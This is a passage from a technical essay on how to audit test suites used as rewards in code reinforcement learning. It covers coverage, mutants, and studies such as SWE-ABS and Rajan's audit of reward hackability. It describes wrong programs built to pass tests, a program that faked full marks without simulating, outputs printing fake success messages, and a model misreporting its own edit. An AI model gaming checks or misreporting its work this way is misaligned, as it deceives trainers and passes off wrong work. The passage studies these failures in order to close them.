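Programs A, B and D all return `True` for 1000, which was not a leap year by the Gregorian rule, and Program C returns `False` for 1996, which was. If the policy only ever wrote these four wrong programs, the suite with 71 percent coverage would be a perfect reward and the suite with full coverage would be a poor one, so a trainer who required full coverage would keep the worse suite.

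However, the smaller suite contains no ordinary year like 2023, so it accepts `return y % 100 != 0`, which is wrong on 3,010 of the 4,000 years. The coverage report would have shown this gap, since the suite never runs the last `return False` in Reference 2.

For a trainer, $\Phi$ is the changing set of programs that the policy will write, and nobody knows its members in advance. This is probably the best practical reason to require coverage. An uncovered branch lets a family of wrong programs earn reward, and the suite will not detect it if the policy starts writing them later.

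Budd and Angluin also linked recognising or constructing adequate test data to deciding whether two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do for all programs. When a modified reference passes a suite, someone has to find out whether it is wrong in a way the tests miss or behaves the same as the original.

### Meeting the requirement without adding a test

A trainer can reach full coverage by changing the reference instead of the tests. Replacing Reference 2 with Reference 1 raises the two-year suite's coverage from 71 to 100 percent, but Program A still earns its reward.

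This can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose a developer has a language model write several reference solutions for each task and keeps the task if at least one reaches the coverage target. This filter favours compact code, such as conditional expressions, table lookups and library calls, in which the coverage tool detects few decisions. It therefore selects references that hide gaps in the tests, especially on tasks with the weakest tests.

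The dependence on layout can also be useful. If a developer writes the reference with one decision per line, as in Reference 2, a line-based tool reports gaps that it would otherwise miss. Developers can also measure several correct solutions and inspect the gaps in each. This takes little extra work when a task already has several solutions, as contest problems often do.

### Tests for uncovered code and tests against wrong patches

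These arguments do not show how much a coverage requirement helps with the programs that models actually write. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They built stronger test suites in stages and ran each version on repairs that had passed the original tests.

In the first stage, an agent running GPT-5 reads the bug report, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes new tests for as many unusual cases as it can. It then checks whether its tests depend too much on the reference patch. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, a generated test required one exact error message. The revised test checks only that the message mentions the expected and actual columns.

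Coverage comes in next. The method selects the lines that matter to the repair by program slicing, which follows the flow of data and control from the changed lines to the lines they depend on and the lines that depend on them. To keep the analysis manageable, it stays within the same function or class. If $L_{\text{rel}}$ is the set of relevant lines and $L_{\text{exec}}$ the set of lines that the tests execute, the coverage is

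$$\text{Coverage}(T, L_{\text{rel}}) = \frac{|L_{\text{exec}} \cap L_{\text{rel}}|}{|L_{\text{rel}}|}.$$

The agent receives this score and the list of relevant lines that never ran, then writes tests to reach them. A careful trainer would use a coverage requirement in much the same way. The measure suits repairs better than coverage of the whole project, because most of the project has nothing to do with the bug.

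In the second stage, a model modifies the reference patch to make up to two versions per task that are subtly wrong but still pass the developers' tests. Three models then vote on whether each version is relevant to the bug and whether it behaves differently from the reference. The agent adds a test to reject any wrong version that passes the improved tests, and loosens any tests that reject a harmless version.

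The vote is necessary because the model does not always do what it claims. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the model reported that it had made the program ignore a grid-line setting, but its code differed from the reference only by a missing comment. The vote agreed with human judgement on 98 percent of 100 randomly chosen versions.

An Astropy task shows what a good wrong version looks like. The program reads data files in which the word "NO" marks a missing value. According to the bug report, it should accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case. The wrong version accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed the existing tests because they used only the first two spellings. A test that included "No" would have run the same line and failed.

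### What coverage guidance added

To measure the effect of each stage, Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that the 30 highest-ranked agents had submitted and the original tests had accepted. The table gives the number of tasks in which the new tests rejected at least one of these patches, and the average fall in the agents' scores:

| Tests | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in score |
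|---|---|---|
| Initial generated tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Plus tests for uncovered code | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Plus tests against wrong patches | 251 | 14.56 points |

Coverage guidance added 8 tasks and about 1 point. Tests against wrong patches added another 53 tasks and 3.26 points. The paper's text gives 44 tasks and 3.21 points for this last step, which does not match its table. The final suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

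Coverage may be worth more than 1 point. The initial tests probably ran most of the relevant code already, because they came from a strong model that could see the reference patch and was told to cover unusual cases. Yu and colleagues do not report how much code those tests left unexecuted, and some of the initial tests' 10.34 points may well have come from running code that the original tests missed. In the study by Li, Xu and colleagues, the original tests for 211 of these tasks executed only about 41 percent of the patched lines. A trainer who started from tests like those could gain much more from coverage guidance.

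Yu and colleagues did not try the wrong patches without coverage guidance, so the experiment cannot show whether the second stage would have found the same 8 tasks by itself. It does show that the suites still accepted wrong patches in dozens of tasks after a serious attempt to reach all the relevant code.

One of the bugs they discuss supports the use of coverage. Sphinx, a documentation generator, has to print Python expressions such as `A[1, 2]` without extra parentheses. But removing the parentheses from `A[()]` gives `A[]`, which is not valid Python. The reference patch checks for this case, but the original tests don't include it, so an agent's patch that always removes the parentheses passed. Condition coverage of the reference should show that the check for an empty pair only ever had one outcome. Branch coverage would show this only if the check were on its own line.

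### The password that was always a string

Issue 10973 in Django is the clearest case of a gap that no coverage measure shows. Django can open a command-line session with a PostgreSQL database by starting a separate program, and the issue asks it to pass the password to that program in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system hands over at the start. Environment variables have to be text. The relevant lines of the reference patch are, in essence:

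```python
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The call to `str` turns a number into text. Without it, Django crashes when it tries to start the program if the password in the settings is a number such as 123456. Agents submitted 25 patches that leave out `str` and still pass, because the original tests use only string passwords such as `'secret'`.

Those tests run the assignment in the reference and in all 25 wrong patches. The `str` call makes no decision, so condition coverage does not measure it, and splitting the line in two would not help. Yu and colleagues' tests caught the mistake by trying an integer password. A reader who sees `str(passwd)` in the reference may wonder whether a password could be something other than a string, but a coverage report does not show this hint.

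Yu and colleagues count patches without `str` as wrong because the function that starts the program requires text. That seems reasonable for a settings file in which people do write numbers. But the issue never mentions numeric passwords, so one could argue that these patches do everything it asked. Wang and colleagues left cases of this kind undecided when they read accepted patches.

### Stronger tests that reject correct programs

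Making a suite stricter can also make it reject correct solutions. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks (10.6 percent) whose tests required details of the reference patch that the bug report does not call for. These tests had already passed the automatic review meant to remove them.

One of the 53 involves the testing tool pytest, which crashed in a strict mode when displaying a value made of raw bytes. The reference patch displays the value safely and also cuts it off at 42 characters. The bug report does not mention a limit, and the display function the patch uses defaults to 240. The new tests allowed at most 42 characters, so they would have rejected a correct repair that showed more.

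Yu and colleagues corrected these tests, and the totals of 251 tasks and 2,184 patches come from the corrected suites. Without the 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches in 206 tasks, and the average score falls by 11.22 points. The effect is still large, so the over-specific tests do not explain the result. Yu and colleagues do not say whether the first two rows of the stage-by-stage comparison also use corrected tests. If those rows use the uncorrected tests, their values are somewhat too high and the gains from the later stages are somewhat too low.

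The method costs about $2.50 and takes 18.5 minutes per task, so a trainer could afford to run it on thousands of tasks. Reading the results by hand would be harder at that scale. At the same error rate, about 1,060 of 10,000 tasks would have over-specific tests, and some correct programs for each of those tasks would receive no reward in training.

### Suites with coverage near 100 percent

A minimum requirement is useful only if some suites fail it, and for short programs hardly any do. In *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the tests that OpenAI's early Codex models wrote for short Python problems already covered over 95 percent of the code on average. The models' input contained only the problem description and the function's header, not the solution.

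*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* compared 40 combinations of model and prompt. Median line coverage was 100 percent for every combination, but the average mutation score ranged from 84 to 96 percent. The correlation between a suite's mutation score and its coverage was only 0.11 for lines and 0.10 for branches.

That study's results are limited because it counted only suites that ran to completion, and the share that did so varied from 16.5 percent for one model to 77.8 percent for another. Coverage was also nearly always 100 percent, so it could not correlate strongly with anything. The low correlations show that coverage was useless for ranking these suites, but it may still be useful where it varies more.

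Coverage varies more elsewhere. The test-writing model trained in *Ockhamareto* produced suites that executed between 23 and 66 percent of statements on five benchmarks. The scoring was strict, with at most five tests per suite and a score of zero for suites that did not run. Still, a coverage requirement that nearly every suite meets on short functions can reject many on larger code, so most rejections will probably come from repository tasks.

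The strongest recent evidence for coverage comes from a replication study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), in which 11 models wrote over 100,000 tests for 318 methods from real Java projects. Each method exists in two versions, one with a known bug and one with the developers' fix. Earlier studies of mostly human-written tests found that the link between coverage and fault detection largely disappears among suites of the same size. For the model-written tests, coverage and mutation score were informative only when the code the model saw could be assumed correct and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes. When that code might itself contain the bug, coverage was unreliable.

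The favourable result applies to trainers with a trusted reference, not to those whose reference may be wrong. It comes from comparing models over many suites, so a trainer could use it to choose a model for writing tests but would learn much less about any single task. The bugs were also earlier versions of the methods on which the researchers measured coverage, so their structure was close to the reference's, which is often not true of a policy's programs.

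### Leaving coverage out of the reward

In *Ockhamareto*, mutation score makes up four-fifths of a suite's basic score, and the share of its tests that the reference passes makes up the rest. The designers gave coverage no weight because it risks assertions that check nothing, and because it is highly correlated with mutation score but strictly weaker.

Their results support this choice. On the main benchmark of 2,126 Python library functions, statement coverage rose from 21.6 to 63.1 percent, although training never rewarded it. This is to be expected. A test cannot reject a mutant without running the changed code, so a model that learns to reject mutants in many parts of a program has to learn to run those parts.

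Higher coverage does not always come with a higher mutation score. Training with the same basic score but without the method's two additions raised statement coverage on repository tasks from 18.6 to 22.9 percent, while the mutation score fell from 16.6 to 13.6. Both changes are small and come from a single small model.

If a suite rejects, for every branch, a version of the reference with an error behind that branch, it also meets the coverage requirement. When a trainer can produce suitable wrong programs, checking coverage therefore doesn't change the final verdict. It still helps locate gaps in the suite, since a list of unexecuted lines is easier to act on than a list of wrong programs that passed.

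### Shrinking a suite by three criteria

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, the paper that introduced EvalPlus, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, to about 80 times as many tests. The enlarged suite was slow to run, so they also looked for small subsets that would be nearly as effective, comparing coverage, mutants and real wrong programs as ways to choose the tests.

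Each subset contained the original tests and as few of the new ones as possible. One kept the branch coverage that the large suite achieved on the reference solutions, another rejected the same mutants, and another rejected the same wrong programs written by language models. To avoid choosing tests with a model's own mistakes in view, they used only the wrong programs of the other models when they evaluated each one. The results for GPT-4, rounded, were:

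| Tests | Average number per problem | Problems GPT-4 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval tests | 10 | 88% |
| Subset that keeps branch coverage | 11 | 86% |
| Subset that rejects the same mutants | 11 | 83% |
| Subset that rejects the same wrong programs | 14 | 79% |
| Subset that does all three | 16 | 78% |
| Full enlarged suite | about 770 | 76% |

The full suite lowered GPT-4's score by about 12 points. The subset of tests needed for coverage accounts for roughly a fifth of that drop, the subset chosen using mutants for a little under half, and the subset chosen using wrong programs for most of it. The coverage and mutant subsets are almost the same size, so their effects differ because of which tests they contain.

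Coverage did so little because the original tests already had nearly all of it. On average, adding fewer than two tests per problem matched the branch coverage of a suite 80 times the size of the original. If a trainer had required full branch coverage of HumanEval's reference solutions, the requirement would have been easy to meet, and most of the wrong programs would still have been rewarded. The functions were short and the models dated from 2023, and the proportions will differ for other tasks, but *SWE-ABS* found the same relationship between coverage and wrong programs on repository repairs three years later.

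### Deciding what to do about an uncovered branch

A threshold is a poor way to enforce the requirement. The suite without 1900, which accepts Program A, scores 86 percent on Reference 2. The four-year suite, which rejects Program A, scores only 89 percent if the reference also checks for invalid years. A threshold of 85 percent keeps both suites, and a threshold of 90 percent discards both. What matters is the reason why each branch is uncovered:

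| Why no test takes the branch | What to do |
|---|---|
| Valid inputs reach it, and the task determines the result | Add a test |
| Valid inputs reach it, but the task leaves part of the result open | Add a test only for the part that the task determines |
| Only invalid inputs reach it | Exempt it |
| No input can reach it | Exempt it and record the argument |
| It runs only in another environment, such as a different operating system | Exempt it unless the task mentions that environment |
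| Nobody has found an input or a proof that there is none | List it as an open gap |

The second row prevents the coverage requirement from leading to tests like the one for pytest. The bug report requires that the program not crash on a bytes value, which a test can check. The limit of 42 characters is the reference author's choice, so a test that reaches the code should accept any reasonable length.

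A trainer can largely automate the search for an input that takes the branch. A model proposes inputs, the coverage tool checks whether any of them takes the branch, and a separate check against the task description determines whether that input is valid. Finding one such valid input shows that the branch is reachable, but failing to find one does not generally prove that it is unreachable. For a small domain, such as the years 1 to 4000, running the reference on every input answers the question.

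Coverage.py leaves a line out of its count if a developer has marked it with the comment `# pragma: no cover`. Many repositories contain such marks, which developers placed for their own reasons, so the report may omit a branch that valid inputs reach. A trainer should switch these marks off and decide which lines to exempt for the task at hand. Exemptions apply only to the reference, not to unexecuted branches in a candidate.

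Repairing the suite or recording an exemption is more complicated than discarding every task with an uncovered branch, but it keeps many of the harder tasks, whose reference solutions handle rare conditions.

Even after every uncovered branch has a test or a recorded reason, the suite still needs further checks. It makes sense to check coverage first because it takes only one measured run of the suite on the reference, while each mutant or wrong program needs its own run. A mutant on a line that no test executes is certain to pass, so running it would waste time on a gap that the trainer could already see.

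## Testing the suite against wrong programs

Coverage shows which parts of the reference the tests ran. To find out how often a suite rewards wrong programs, a trainer has to collect wrong programs, run the suite on each one and count how many pass. If $a$ of $n$ pass, the estimated false acceptance rate is $a/n$.

The four-year suite accepts Programs B, C and D and rejects Program A, so its rate on these four is 75 percent. The suite with only 1000 and 1996 rejects all four. Neither figure predicts what would happen in training, because the four programs are illustrations and not a sample of what a policy writes. The value of the measurement depends on where the wrong programs come from:

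| Source of wrong programs | What they can reveal | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants of the reference | Weak checks, and missing inputs for the reference's own decisions | Mistakes in programs built differently |
| Past human submissions | Mistakes people really make | Mistakes typical of models, and tasks with no archive |
| Samples from the policy or its base model | Mistakes the suite will meet early in training | Mistakes that appear only later |
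| Programs written to pass while being wrong | Gaps that no ordinary attempt has hit yet | How often the policy would hit them |

### Mutants of the reference

Mutants are the easiest wrong programs to make, because a tool can produce them from the reference automatically. Four kinds of small change to Reference 2 give 16 mutants:

| Change | Mutants | Rejected by the four-year suite |
|---|---|---|
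| Replace one `==` with `!=` | 3 | 3 |
| Swap one returned `True` or `False` | 4 | 4 |
| Delete one `if` and the `return` under it | 3 | 3 |
| Raise or lower one divisor by 1 | 6 | 6 |

The four-year suite has a mutation score of 100 percent on this list, and it still accepts Program B.

The score depends on which mutants are on the list. Doubling or halving each divisor produces six more. Changing 100 to 50 gives a program equivalent to the reference, because a year divisible by 50 but not by 100 is never divisible by 4, so that mutant does not count. The suite rejects two of the other five. It accepts the change from 400 to 200, which is wrong on 10 years, the change from 4 to 8, which is wrong on 480, and the change from 4 to 2, which is wrong on 1,000 because it makes years like 2022 leap years. Over both lists, the suite rejects 18 of 21 mutants, or 86 percent.

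Adding 1800, 2020 and 2022 to the suite brings the score back to 100 percent. The mutants led to better tests, since the new ones also reject Program C, which returns `False` for 2020, and Program D, which returns `True` for 1800. But Program B passes all seven tests, because every year tested is after 1582. None of the small changes to Reference 2 introduces a comparison with a date.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) leaves out duplicates and mutants that are not valid programs, as well as equivalent mutants. It also checks whether the tests that expose a real bug reject the mutant, since a mutant that resembles no real mistake is of little use for judging a suite. Mutants written by a language model may resemble real bugs more closely than mutants made by fixed rules. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's mutants improved the detection of real faults by nearly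 30 percent over the best rule-based method.

A mutant can also be based on the task description. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) has about 74 mutants for each of 165 open-source applications, and each mutant breaks one requirement in the application's specification. In one example, a `run` command must accept several file paths, but the mutant ignores the second, so a test that supplies only one path does not detect the mutant. These mutants depend much less on the structure of the reference. If the leap-year task had a written requirement that the century rule applies from year 1, a mutant that breaks that requirement could be Program B.

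Egashira and colleagues then had six coding agents write test suites from the specifications alone. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote suites that rejected 55.5 percent of the mutants, although 96 percent of its tests passed on the reference application. Passing on the reference shows that a test is valid, at least by the reference's standards, but a suite made almost entirely of valid tests can still miss nearly half of the wrong programs.

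### Mistakes that people and models make

Contest sites archive human submissions with their official verdicts, which makes them a convenient source of wrong programs that are already labelled. *HARDTESTGEN* used these submissions, along with model-written programs, to evaluate HardTests, its collection of 26,600 contest problems with generated tests.

HardTests bases its worst-case inputs, one of the four types described earlier, on imagined wrong programs. A model describes several flawed solutions, such as brute force or a standard algorithm that ignores one constraint. It then works out when each would fail and writes a function to generate inputs that trigger those failures. Another generated program checks that every input obeys the problem's constraints. The whole process cost about 23 cents per problem with GPT-4o.

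The researchers submitted model-written programs to the contest site Codeforces, and for AtCoder problems they ran the site's official tests, which had been public. Submitting every program to a contest site would take far too long during training, but it works for a one-time audit. They then compared the official verdicts with those of three sets of tests, including the ones from TACO and CodeContests, two older collections of contest problems. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, so it equals one minus the false rejection rate.

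| Programs written by | TACO: precision / recall | CodeContests: precision / recall | HardTests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2 / 78.9 | 61.8 / 89.6 | 81.5 / 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| People | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

The paper's headline gains, 11.2 points of precision and 11.0 points of recall, are the averages of the eight comparisons in this table. HardTests is 18 points more precise than TACO on programs by the smallest model but 2 points less precise on programs by people, so an audit using only human submissions would have shown no gain in precision. *HARDTESTGEN* attributes the difference to running time. Among the wrong programs, 30 percent of those by models were too slow, compared with 15 percent of those by people, so large inputs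 could catch a larger share of the models' programs.

Precision also depends on how many programs in the sample are correct, so a figure measured on one model's programs is a poor guide to another's. On the hardest problems, TACO's tests had a precision of 17.8 percent on the 7B model's programs, and HardTests had 55.9 percent. Together with the recall, this means that for every 100 correct programs in the sample, TACO's tests accepted about 415 wrong ones and HardTests about 75. The same tests would have much higher precision on a stronger model's programs, because more of those programs would be correct. The rate $a/n$ doesn't depend on the number of correct programs, because it counts only wrong ones, but it still depends on which wrong programs are in the sample.

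*HARDTESTGEN* also trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems with each of the two suites as the reward. On 105 benchmark problems, first attempts succeeded 38.5 percent of the time before training, 37.0 percent after training with TACO, and 39.4 percent after training with HardTests. With only 105 problems, the gap between the suites is too small to show much about which works better as a reward.

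For a reward suite, the most relevant wrong programs are the ones the policy itself writes. The trainer can sample them from the base model before training and from the policy at intervals during training. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues collected varied wrong solutions to contest problems by using models of several sizes and prompts that imitate programmers of different skill. The best of their generated suites caught 93 percent of such solutions, more than the tests that came with the problems. About 4,000 of the problems had come with five tests or fewer.

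They also needed to shrink these suites, because running every test on every candidate takes a lot of compute. They tried choosing tests by code coverage, found it ineffective for contest problems, and instead chose tests by which wrong solutions each one exposes. The paper gives no figures for the coverage attempt. The same procedure produced both the programs used to choose the tests and those used to measure the error detection rate, so the rate for the reduced suites may be somewhat inflated.

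### How to tell that a program is wrong

An audit needs correctness labels that don't come from the suite. If "wrong" meant "fails the suite", the false acceptance rate would be zero by definition.

One alternative is to compare a program with the reference, but this also counts differences in behavior that the task doesn't specify. Wang and colleagues read 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference patch and could not decide whether 51 of them were correct. Another option is a larger suite, but it has errors too. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) labels mutants by running them on EvalPlus's extended suites and acknowledges that these are imperfect.

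In one part of Zhang's experiment, a more extensive test suite flagged as suspect 2,821 programs that had earned the training reward by passing short suites. Zhang classified every one of them using written criteria, each signed off by a person. A program could be flagged because it was wrong, or because of an extra test that rejects correct code, an invalid input, a convention of the reference that the task does not require, or a time or memory limit. As Zhang corrected the criteria, the share of suspects that were really wrong fell from 69 to 60 and then to 48 percent. By the last count, more than half of the apparent false acceptances were not the model's mistakes.

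Zhang found that the lack of a passing program is not reliable evidence that the tests are wrong, because five training runs that share the same wrong convention produce the same result.

The best evidence that a program is wrong is a valid input for which its output violates the task description. For Program B, that input is the year 1000. Anyone can check the program's answer against the rule in the description, without the suite or either reference.

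*Veritas* (2026) applies a similar standard to the programs that judge agents' work. A model reads the judging code and reports suspected flaws. Each report must cite code that exists and survive another model's attempt to refute it. Where possible, the researchers then write a solution that demonstrates the flaw and run it against the real judge. They count a flaw as confirmed only after running such a counterexample. In an audit of 82 tasks with about 43,000 lines of judging code, 715 reports cited real code, and 158 of those survived refutation. Most of the rejected reports described intended behaviour or exaggerated the harm, so counting every report would have greatly overestimated the number of flaws.

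Reading a judge can reveal flaws like the one in a gene expression task, where the judge calculated precision only over the genes that belonged in the answer. As a result, programs were not penalized for listing extra genes.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which has agents rebuild old software, found a similar case by running a program. A 134-line program that did no simulation got full marks on the paper's fluid dynamics task. It evaluated exact solutions printed in the task's specification and set a diagnostic value to zero. To confirm the flaw, the researchers copied an agent's program, renamed one output and reran the hidden tests, and every check passed.

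That project found 28 defects in its tests, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Running the reference solution could not show whether the test or the model was wrong, since it only confirms that the tests agree with the reference. They recommend adding checks worked out by hand, because "expectations copied from the implementation test nothing".

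### Rajan's audit of training tasks

Samples of ordinary attempts can miss a gap in the tests that the policy finds only after long training. A trainer can look for such gaps in advance by asking a model for wrong programs that pass the tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* does this for short functions by showing a model the description, the reference solution and the tests. SWE-ABS applies the same idea to repository repairs.

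*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used it to estimate how many tasks have this weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote incorrect patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the patches were run against the project's own tests. If the first patches failed, the model received the failure logs and tried again, for up to three rounds. A task counted as weak if at least one patch passed.

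| | SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a usable result | 49 | 16 |
| Tasks that accepted a wrong patch | 14 (29%) | 4 (25%) |
| Approximate 95% interval | 18 to 42% | 10 to 50% |
| Attempts | Up to three rounds | One patch per task |

Rajan sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of repository tasks made for training, but four dropped out for technical reasons. The intervals, calculated here from the counts, are wide because the samples have only 49 and 16 tasks. They are also reliable only if the tasks are a random sample, and the 49 came from just two of the benchmark's twelve projects, Astropy and Django.

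The true share of weak tasks could be higher or lower than 29 percent. The audit used only one model, and later rounds raised the number of weak tasks on SWE-bench Verified from 9 to 14, so a stronger or more persistent attacker would likely find more. The audit may also have counted some tasks as weak by mistake. Rajan asked the model to write wrong patches but describes no independent check that the accepted ones are wrong. When a model wrote faulty versions for SWE-ABS, one "fault" was a missing comment.

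To test whether real systems benefit from weak tests, Rajan used the public results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and compared each submission's success rate on the 14 weak tasks with its rate on the other 35. The rate was 25.6 points higher on the weak tasks on average. Some of this difference could arise because the weak tasks are also easier, so Rajan then compared only tasks that human developers had rated as similarly difficult. The difference fell to 14.1 points, with a 95 percent interval of 11.8 to 16.5, and 123 of the 134 submissions did better on the weak tasks.

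All 134 submissions attempt the same 49 tasks. If the 14 weak tasks are easier in some way that the ratings miss, every submission will show it, and adding submissions will not help. The narrow interval reflects the number of submissions, not the number of tasks. Adjusting for the ratings alone removed almost half of the difference, and a finer measure of difficulty might remove more. Rajan reads the result as evidence that models' wrong patches pass more often on weak tasks. That is plausible, but the comparison uses only pass rates, and reading the passing patches would be a more direct test.

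### Repairing weak suites

Rajan also tried to repair 11 of the SWE-bench tasks by having a model write tests to reject the wrong patches. A language model then judged, without running any code, whether each new test would do so, and approved repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan then ran a sample of eight approved tests. Six failed on the reference patch, one could not run in its test file, and one worked as the judge had predicted. The errors were basic. For example, the new test for Django issue 11276, which concerns escaping special characters, expected `escape()` to turn the codes back into characters, the opposite of what it does. The judge had reasoned correctly about what the test would check but missed that the expectation was wrong.

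In the revised procedure, each new test first had to pass on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (62 percent) failed. A failed test led to another attempt, and 9 of the 11 tasks ended up with approved tests. The judge still decided whether those tests would reject the wrong patches, although running them on the patches would have shown this directly. The 62 percent comes from one model writing tests for only 11 tasks.

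Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, build tests from faulty programs on a larger scale. They start from about 3,300 contest problems. For each one:

1. A model writes many faulty programs, and the researchers run them on the existing tests.
2. They keep the programs that pass some tests but not all, and only one of those that pass exactly the same tests.
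3. A model sees these programs and writes inputs meant to break at least one of them.
4. A generated checker discards inputs that break the problem's rules, and the reference supplies the expected outputs.
5. They keep the tests on which at least one faulty program fails, group the tests that catch the same programs, and pick from each group.

Grouping prevents the suite from filling up with tests that all expose the same mistake. Every method used about 40 tests per problem. Qwen3-32B scored 67.8 percent on LiveCodeBench when trained on these tests and 65.4 percent when trained on the original tests. A reward that gives a little credit for passing some tests raised the score to 68.4 percent.

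But the second step discards the programs a trainer should worry about most, the faulty ones that look correct because they pass every existing test. If the existing tests were the four-year suite, this step would discard Programs B, C and D and keep Program A, which the suite already rejects. The new tests may still catch some of the discarded programs by chance, and the improvement in training suggests that they do. A better filter would keep programs that pass the existing tests but fail a stronger check, such as comparison with the reference on many random inputs.

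The method can also penalize correct programs. The checker rejected about 30 percent of the generated tests, and manual inspection found that about 10 percent of the rest were also invalid. Zhang and colleagues justify partial credit by noting that an invalid test can otherwise deprive a correct program of its whole reward. Partial credit reduces this loss, but the program still earns much less than it should.

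### How many wrong programs an audit needs

Suppose an audit finds no false acceptances. By the same calculation as for the random leap years, a suite with a true rate of $r$ rejects $n$ independently drawn wrong programs with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest plausible rate at 95 percent confidence:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a suite accepts none of 100 wrong programs, the rate at which it accepts wrong programs is below about 3 percent. If it accepts none of 300, the rate is below about 1 percent. If it accepts one, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of wrong programs tested.

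Even a limit of 3 percent can be too loose when the policy rarely succeeds. If only 2 percent of its programs are correct and the suite accepts 3 percent of the wrong ones, about 60 percent of the rewards go to wrong programs. Keeping that share below 1 percent would require a false acceptance rate of about 0.02 percent. To show that the rate is this low, the suite would have to reject all of about 14,500 wrong programs.

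The limit holds only for the distribution the programs came from. If 300 wrong samples from the base model all make the mistake in Program A, the four-year suite rejects every one, and the estimated rate is below 1 percent. If the policy later learns about the calendar reform and writes Program B, the suite accepts it every time. The 300 programs also have to be independent draws, because 300 copies or light edits of the same program provide little more evidence than one program.

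Pooling results across tasks can also hide a broken suite. If a trainer takes one wrong program from each of 300 tasks and the suites reject them all, the average rate at which suites accept wrong programs is probably below 1 percent. But one task in 150 could still have a suite that accepts every wrong program, and a policy that trains on that task will be rewarded for any wrong program it writes.

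This calculation doesn't cover wrong programs written to pass the suite, because they weren't sampled from the policy. A single such program that passes proves that the suite has a gap. If none pass, the result still doesn't limit how often the policy's own wrong programs pass.

If a trainer adds tests until the suite rejects every collected wrong program, the measured rate of accepted wrong programs is 0 out of $n$ by construction. Measuring the improved suite requires wrong programs that were not used to improve it.

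### Checking the audit itself

An audit can wrongly make a test suite look perfect, and *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) describes one such case. GateTruth uses mutants to audit tests for hardware designs, where a model writes the description of a circuit and a test program simulates it. Bhadra required each test program to catch at least 95 percent of the mutants of a reference design, and at first reported that all 60 test programs in the project's own collection did so.

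An outside review then found a flaw in the audit program. If the hidden test files were missing, every mutant would fail with the same setup error, and the program would count each failure as a catch. When Bhadra deliberately ran it on one design without those files, it reported all 11 mutants as caught, although no test had run. The corrected audit runs the unmodified reference first and stops if the reference fails.

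Other corrections concerned what counts as a catch:

- Of 1,245 mutants, 96 did not compile. The tests had nothing to do with their failure, so Bhadra removed them from the count.
- Bhadra had excluded 72 mutants by hand as equivalent to the reference. When the tests ran on them, they caught 36, which therefore could not have been equivalent.
- A slow simulation can exceed its time limit simply because the computer is busy. Bhadra now runs mutants one at a time, retries a timeout once with a longer limit, and does not count a second timeout as a catch.

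After these corrections, 46 of the 60 test programs met the 95 percent requirement. The 14 that fell short included seven of the ten that Bhadra had revised to meet it, so the earlier scores of those seven were partly due to the faulty count.

Running the reference first also found a defect in RTLLM, a benchmark of 50 designs. Its reference design for a divider fails the benchmark's own tests, with a wrong result for 123 divided by 123. Three other designs did not run properly in the simulator, which may not be the benchmark's fault. For the remaining 46, the tests caught a median of 74 percent of mutants, and they caught less than 95 percent for 33 designs. They caught none for three designs, and the missed mutants for two of these included an inverted output. These results come from one simulator and few mutants per design, but tests that accept an inverted output are weak.

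Bhadra also ran the audit on a deliberately empty test program, which should catch nothing and scored 0. The equivalent check for a reward suite is to run it on a program that must fail. In a repair task, that program can be the code with the original bug, because a harness that accepts it is probably not running the tests.

An audit that uses only wrong programs cannot detect a suite that rejects everything. Before any training, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested two versions of a code checker on wrong programs. The faulty version accepted 55.7 percent of them, including programs fitted to the visible tests and programs that printed a fake success message. The strict version accepted none. But the code trials contained no correct programs, so a checker that failed every program would have scored as well as the strict one.

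An audit should therefore include several correct programs, written as differently as possible. For the leap-year task, these could be Reference 1, Reference 2 and the version that divides by 25 and 16. The audit should run the suite on each program more than once, because some tests give different results on the same program. Egashira and colleagues ran every suite three times on the reference application and dropped any test whose result changed.

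## What accepted wrong programs do during training

How much of the reward goes to wrong programs depends on how often the policy succeeds as well as on the suite's two error rates. Write $\alpha$ for the false acceptance rate, $\beta$ for the false rejection rate and $s$ for the share of candidates that are correct. The share of rewarded programs that are wrong is

$$w = \frac{\alpha(1-s)}{\alpha(1-s) + (1-\beta)s}.$$

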